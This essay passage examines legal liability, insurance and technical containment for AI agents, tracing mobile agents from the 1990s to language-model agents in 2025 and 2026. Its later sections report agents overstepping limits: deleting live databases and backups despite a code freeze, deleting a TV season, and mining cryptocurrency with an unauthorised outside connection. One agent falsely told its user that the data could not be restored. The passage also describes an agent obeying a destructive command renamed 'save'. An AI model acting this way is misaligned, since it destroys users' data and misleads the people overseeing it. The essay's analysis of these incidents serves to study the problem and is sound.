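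In a negligence claim, it is often best to hold the provider responsible, because it can fix a fault once for everybody. If 100,000 users each spent a minute a month working around a bug, they would lose nearly 1,700 hours a month to something one engineer might fix in a week. It is better to hold the user responsible when the user's instruction caused the harm, as when John tells his agent to reload 25 shops' websites every minute. A user who instructs an agent to attack a named person should answer for the attack, however the agent words it.

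Providers can try to pass the loss on by contract. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves the losses from its AI agent with the client. Such a term may bind the client who accepted it, but it cannot remove the rights of others who did not, such as a shop or a bystander.

The developer of the language model is harder to hold liable. The restaurant would have to show that the model caused the harm, rather than the provider's instructions or tools. Even then, a model that makes occasional mistakes is not necessarily defective, since models are widely known to make them. The developer is more likely to be liable if it advertised the model as safe for unattended work on servers, or knew of a dangerous fault and did not disclose it.

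Sometimes the host is to blame. A shop that alters a visiting agent, or hides instructions on its page to make the agent buy something, should pay for the result. But the agent's provider may share the blame if it left out an obvious protection. Heckman and Wobbrock describe an agent that refuses a hacker's command to delete every file, then obeys when the hacker gives the same command under the name "save". The user who lost the files considers suing both the hacker and the agent's maker.

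### What Europe's product rules cover

The European Union has replaced its 1985 product liability law with a directive that clearly covers software. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces a recital that lists AI systems as examples of software, whether a company sells them alone or builds them into another product. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from 9 December.

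A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, so a company will find it harder to use that learning as an excuse. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. The maker of a defective component, which could be a language model, can also be liable.

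The main limits are on who can claim and for what. European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes the directive as covering damage to natural persons, meaning people, not companies. They can claim for injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data that they did not use for work. John may have a claim if an agent deletes his family photographs, but not if it spends $390 on the wrong camera, because then he has only lost money. A restaurant company cannot claim for its booking system. The directive therefore does more for individual users and bystanders than for most hosts.

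A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped the restaurant. It covered claims based on fault, including those brought by companies. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

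The debate resumed in 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents had raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a system is on the market. The product directive offers little help with such harm. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing liability rules back. One Green member argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes, but the product rules already cover exploding chargers. They leave a gap in cases like the restaurant's, where a company loses money or data and cannot find out whose carelessness was to blame.

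### Personal data

An agent can also harm people by revealing their personal information. Heckman and Wobbrock suggested that if John's agent passed his credit details to another agent, and John had not known this could happen, he might recover his losses from the designer of his agent. But American privacy law protected information only if its holder had taken reasonable steps to keep it private. They feared that data inside an unprotected mobile agent might count as public, like a page on an open web server.

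European law places duties on whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Suppose John's agent sends its provider a screenshot of his past orders, which includes the address where he sent his sister a present. The General Data Protection Regulation exempts John, because he is shopping for private purposes, but not the provider. The provider needs a lawful reason to handle the sister's address, should collect no more than the task requires and must keep the address secure. If the address leaks, the provider may have to notify a regulator within 72 hours. The sister can claim compensation even if the leak caused her only distress. A company that has an agent read its customers' e-mails has most of these duties itself.

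Under Article 10 of UNCITRAL's Model Law, using an automated system does not by itself excuse a company for breaking the law, including data-protection law.

### Should agents have legal status?

If the law gave agents their own legal status, as it does companies, an agent could own money, sign contracts and be sued. According to Balke and Eymann, this would explain how an agent can make a valid contract without stretching the rules on consent. It would also relieve users of much of the risk.

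Giving agents legal status could also help the people they injure. If the law had required the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh to have legal status and a $10,000 deposit before publishing anything, Shambaugh could have sued it without finding its anonymous operator. The restaurant could likewise claim from an agent's deposit and leave the user, the provider and the model developer to argue over who should refill it. Accepting this doesn't require believing that agents are conscious, since companies have legal status without being conscious. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots.

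The main objection is that the people behind an agent could use its legal status to avoid liability. In Heckman and Wobbrock's scenario, the server agent causes a client to lose $50,000 in one visit out of 2,000. That is an expected loss of $25 a visit, which a $5 backup would prevent. A provider that has to pay for the whole loss will make the backup. If the agent is the only defendant and has $1,000, the provider's expected loss is at most 50 cents a visit, so it saves money by leaving the backup out, and the client recovers only $1,000 of the $50,000.

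Companies create the same problem, but they have directors with legal duties, and courts sometimes make owners pay if they have abused the company form. A company's identity is also clearer than an agent's. Balke and Eymann ask whether an agent's identity lies in its software or its hardware, and what happens if these are spread across several owners' machines. If an agent with $1,000 copies itself ten times, someone has to decide which copy has the money.

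Legislators and judges have mostly sided with the objectors. The European Parliament changed its position in 2020, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. In the chatbot case, Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which would have left the passenger with a claim against a chatbot that had no money. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it.

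A larger deposit would weaken the objection, but a provider with 1,000 agents would have to set aside $50 million to cover one $50,000 loss by each, though hardly any would ever cause one. Insurance could cover the same losses for much less, and it can cover the provider or the user without giving the agent legal status.

### Registration and insurance

Yip and Cunningham borrow a comparison with cars from Mamdani and Pitt. A driver registers a vehicle, passes a test and buys insurance before using roads that belong to someone else. If the driver injures someone, that person can use the registration to find out whom to sue, and the insurance pays the damages.

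Registering each agent would be harder than registering each car, because a program can create and delete thousands of agents in a day. It would be more practical to register providers and anyone who runs their own agent, and to have each agent identify the registered party. Balke and Eymann doubted that a register would justify its cost, since traders could put the same information in their contracts. That works for a shop and its regular customers, but a bystander has no contract to look at.

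Suppose one agent in 10,000 causes a $50,000 loss each year. An insurer that covered 100,000 agents would expect ten claims a year, totaling $500,000, and could pay them by charging $5 per agent plus its own costs. It could charge less for agents that make backups or cannot spend more than $400, which would reward careful design before anything goes wrong.

But agents are more likely than cars to fail at the same time. If a faulty update to a popular model made 5 per cent of those agents wipe a server on the same day, the claims would come to $250 million, or 500 years of premiums. Insurers would therefore have to limit their payouts or the number of agents they cover that use the same model. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related losses from their business policies, although specialist firms had started to sell cover for agents.

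Compulsory insurance would also not cover people who ignore the requirement, such as an anonymous operator who runs an agent from home. Britain partly solves this problem for cars by having motor insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. Providers could pay into a similar fund for damage by agents that nobody can trace. Even without such a law, a company that lets outside agents work on its servers could ask for proof of insurance first, as many venues do with caterers.

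## Whether technical limits are enough

In the 1990s, website owners mostly welcomed uncontained agents and were wary of well-contained ones, which suggests that containment alone does not make agents acceptable. A host that could contain an agent completely, however, might not care who had sent it or whether anyone had insured it.

### Contained agents that few hosts wanted

By 1998, hosts using Telescript or D'Agents could identify an agent's user and limit what the agent consumed. Gray and colleagues thought security might be the most critical issue, writing that a system without such protection "can never be used in real applications". In *Mobile Agents and the Future of the Internet* (1999), Kotz and Gray believed hosts could already protect a machine adequately against malicious agents. They predicted that within a few years nearly all major websites would be able and willing to host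 mobile code or mobile agents. An earlier version of the paper, *Mobile Code* (1999), had predicted this would happen within five years.

Five years later, hardly any did. General Magic had withdrawn Telescript by 1998. *Mobile Agents: Right Concept, Wrong Approach* (Johansen, 2004) reports that researchers had built more than 100 mobile-agent systems, but that most added little to the earlier ones.

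Four of the ten reasons in *Mobile Agents: Ten Reasons for Failure* (Vigna, 2004) concern security. Hosts cannot easily decide whose identity to check, a malicious host can "brainwash" an agent, an agent cannot keep secrets from the machine that runs it, and a network that carries agents could also carry worms (malicious programs that spread by themselves). The other six are that mobile agents usually performed worse than simpler methods, were hard to design, write and test, and needed both special software on every host and a language that agents and hosts shared.

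Even the security reasons are only partly about danger to the host. Brainwashing and lost secrets mainly harm the user, and a host's sandbox doesn't prevent them. John would have had good reason to keep his agent on his own computer even if every shop had a perfect sandbox.

Kotz and Gray called the lack of a "killer" application the most important hurdle for agents, because ordinary methods could do most individual tasks just as well. They also expected some sites to refuse agents for commercial reasons, either to protect their advertising income or because a badly written agent can make a good service look bad, and containing the agent addresses neither concern.

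The saving that had justified mobile agents was also smaller than it looked. Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna (2007), in *Is Code Still Moving Around?*, point out that an agent collecting results grows at every stop. Suppose its code takes up $c$ kilobytes and each of $n$ shops adds $d$ kilobytes. On a tour that ends at home, the network carries

$$(n+1)c + d(1+2+\dots+n) = (n+1)\left(c + \frac{nd}{2}\right)$$

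kilobytes. If John's software instead sends a copy of the code to each shop and gets one result back from each, the total is $n(c+d)$. With 25 shops, 20 kilobytes of code and 2 kilobytes of results per shop, the tour takes 1,170 kilobytes and the separate copies take 550. Even if the agent keeps only the best three quotes, as White's did, the tour takes 664. It still spares John's own slow connection, which carries only the first and last trips, but that mattered less as connections became faster.

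Carzaniga and colleagues call security arguably the primary reason mobile agents failed. But they find it hard to say whether the lack of a secure system caused the lack of applications or resulted from it.

Web browsers suggest that demand mattered at least as much. Whenever John opens a modern web page, his computer runs a stranger's code, usually written in JavaScript. Carzaniga and colleagues describe this fetching and running of code as by far the most widely used kind of mobile code. It is easier to secure than a travelling agent because the code stays on one machine, but John still accepts some risk to get the page he wants. Cloud companies also run strangers' programs, because the strangers pay them. A mobile agent offered a shop much less, since customers could already reach it through its website.

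This history is weaker evidence against technical limits than it appears, because many mobile agents did not have them. Aglets was probably the most popular of the Java systems, but Carzaniga and colleagues note that the software running its agents did not control their use of resources, although IBM's security model had called for this. McDonald and Yasinsac's *Trust in Mobile Agent Systems* still held that security had to mature a great deal before mobile agents could succeed. Roth's *Obstacles to the Adoption of Mobile Agents* (2004) says that the only widespread mobile agents were malware, which does not need a host's consent.

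### Robots that hosts admitted on trust

Search robots became part of everyday life because they brought visitors, even though nobody could make them obey robots.txt. At the cost assumed for the restaurants, 0.14 cents for five pages, a robot that reads a camera shop's 500 pages once a month costs the shop 14 cents a month. One extra sale from the search engine, with a profit of $40, would pay for almost 24 years of visits.

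Many website owners did more than tolerate these robots. Since 2005 they have published sitemaps, which list pages to help search engines find everything on a site. Search engines also took over one of the jobs that researchers had intended for mobile agents. Carzaniga and colleagues write that building a search engine from mobile agents was not worth the effort once people had adopted Google and its rivals.

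Search robots were partly contained, though. A robot that sends requests cannot delete a shop's files unless the shop's server lets it, so every site had some access control, even if its owner had never thought about robots. Hosts could rely on the robots' good behavior for the rest because a typical visit did little harm and might bring a customer, but they would have been foolish to run a stranger's code on the same terms.

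The later treatment of AI crawlers supports this explanation. Many site owners who welcome search robots want to block or charge crawlers that collect training data, which may put the same load on a server but send few visitors back.

### Damage inside the limits

The language-model agents of 2025 and 2026 had many uses. People gave them access to valuable systems, and some agents did serious damage there.

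In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had imposed a "code and action freeze", which prohibited any changes to the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reports. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

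In this case, evidently no technical limit outside the agent enforced the freeze, so it was a norm rather than a policy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". NDTV quotes his announcement that Replit had started automatically separating development databases from live ones to prevent this "categorically". An agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, even if it ignores every instruction.

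A separate testing environment did not protect the live data of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in that environment. The agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that the volume held both the live data and the recent backups, and that PocketOS eventually recovered the data. It cautions that some details come from the chatbot's own account. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

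PocketOS confined the agent's task to a test environment but did not limit its credentials. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent used a "root" token, which works like a master password and gave more access than PocketOS had realised. PocketOS could have kept the token away from the agent, and Railway could have refused to delete live data and its backups in one step. Waiting a day before deleting backups would have protected every customer, including those who had never thought about agents.

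In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server. If these reports are right, a basic access rule was missing, since few tasks can require permission to delete a finished season.

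A team at Alibaba trained an agent called ROME by rewarding it for completing tasks. Early one morning during training, the company's cloud firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but when it compared the alert times with its training records, it found that the suspicious traffic always occurred while the agent was running code. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's report, describes how the agent had used some of the processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. The agent had not been asked to do either, and did not need to do so to complete its tasks.

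A meter would probably have missed the mining. If a training job may use eight processors for a day, the meter reads 192 processor-hours whether they train or mine. Restricting network access was more promising, because mining earns nothing unless the machine can connect to the outside. The team's sandbox system can restrict each task's connections, so those restrictions were presumably either too loose or not in force on these servers, though the firewall did raise an alert.

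The team responded by creating examples of safe behaviour for later training. This may make the agent less likely to misuse its processors, but the restriction then depends again on the agent's own behaviour. Newer models have also sometimes got past weak simulated containment in tests, so a sandbox that was adequate for one model may not be for its successor.

### Limits that people waive

Many agents ask their user to approve risky actions, which works only if the user reads the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code's users accepted 93 per cent of them, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. Anthropic blames "approval fatigue", in which people who see many requests stop paying attention to them.

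If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user will approve 99.9 per cent of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The command would not run, but the testers did not know that the study was about approvals. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

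The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live database. But other figures suggest that the form of the question matters too. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. They seem to think harder about an occasional plan than about the two-hundredth request to approve a single command.

Many users waive the permission checks meant to protect them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with these checks bypassed. By June 2026, nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let shell commands run without a permission request, and many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can do almost anything.

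In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace most of these requests with an automatic check of risky actions by another model. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment (89 per cent). In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, it missed 17 per cent. Anthropic acknowledged then that the check was arguably worse for anyone who reviewed every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

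Anthropic, which sells the product it was testing, also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. These figures do not measure how often harm occurs across all sessions, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

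If an agent proposed ten dangerous commands in a year, then at the rates in the experiment, about nine would get past the testers and one would get past the automatic check. A single missed command could delete the live database. It is safer to give the agent no access to that database, and its user then doesn't have to decide whether to approve such a command.

### The case for better limits

Supporters of technical limits can accept all of this evidence. In their view, the recent failures show that people put limits in the wrong places or left them out. To fix this, Replit could separate its databases, Railway could delay deletions, and Alibaba could close off the network. None of these measures depends on finding the person responsible, so they would work equally well against an agent with an anonymous operator.

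Supporters of technical limits can also argue that the law acts too late to replace them. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Amazon won an injunction against Perplexity 125 days after suing, and the injunction never took effect. Even when a court awards damages for a deleted season of television, it cannot restore the season.

This is a strong argument against relying on lawsuits alone. But the prospect of paying damages can prevent harm, as it did for the provider that made the $5 backup. Replit announced its separation within days of Lemkin's public complaint, which suggests the measure was feasible and the company had lacked a strong enough reason to introduce it earlier. Either Railway or PocketOS could have prevented the other loss, and technical knowledge alone does not determine which of them should have paid for the precaution.

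The argument for better limits is also hard to test if its supporters choose the limits after an accident, because somebody can name a restriction that would have prevented almost any accident. To make the argument testable, supporters would have to publish their limits in advance and count later harm within those limits as evidence against the argument. Some harms would still be hard to cover, such as the blog post about Scott Shambaugh, which used no more computing than a harmless post.

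The available incident counts cannot show whether technical limits are enough. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, which sells data security, reports 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. That would be about one in 5,300 tasks if the cases came from a million tasks, or one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. The count also does not show which limits were in place or whether anyone could identify the people responsible.

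A large cloud company could collect better evidence by running similar agents under identical limits and randomly dividing the customers who send them into two groups. One group would have to identify themselves to anyone their agents harmed and accept liability up to a fixed amount. The other would keep the usual terms. If both groups had the same rate of incidents, identification and liability would seem to add little to prevention, though they might still help victims get compensation. If the first group had a much lower rate, technical limits alone would not have been enough.

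Such an experiment would have to be big. Suppose one run in 10,000 normally causes damage and liability halves that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company would need about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.0001+0.00005)}{(0.0001-0.00005)^2} \approx 470{,}000$$

runs in each group, and more if each customer's runs tend to go wrong together. The first group would have about 24 incidents and the second about 47. Comparing countries with different liability laws would be cheaper but less reliable, because companies often sell the same agent everywhere and the strictest country may influence its design for all the others.

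The company should also record how many outside hosts agree to admit each group's agents, because mobile agents did little recorded damage in the 1990s and yet hardly anyone would admit them.
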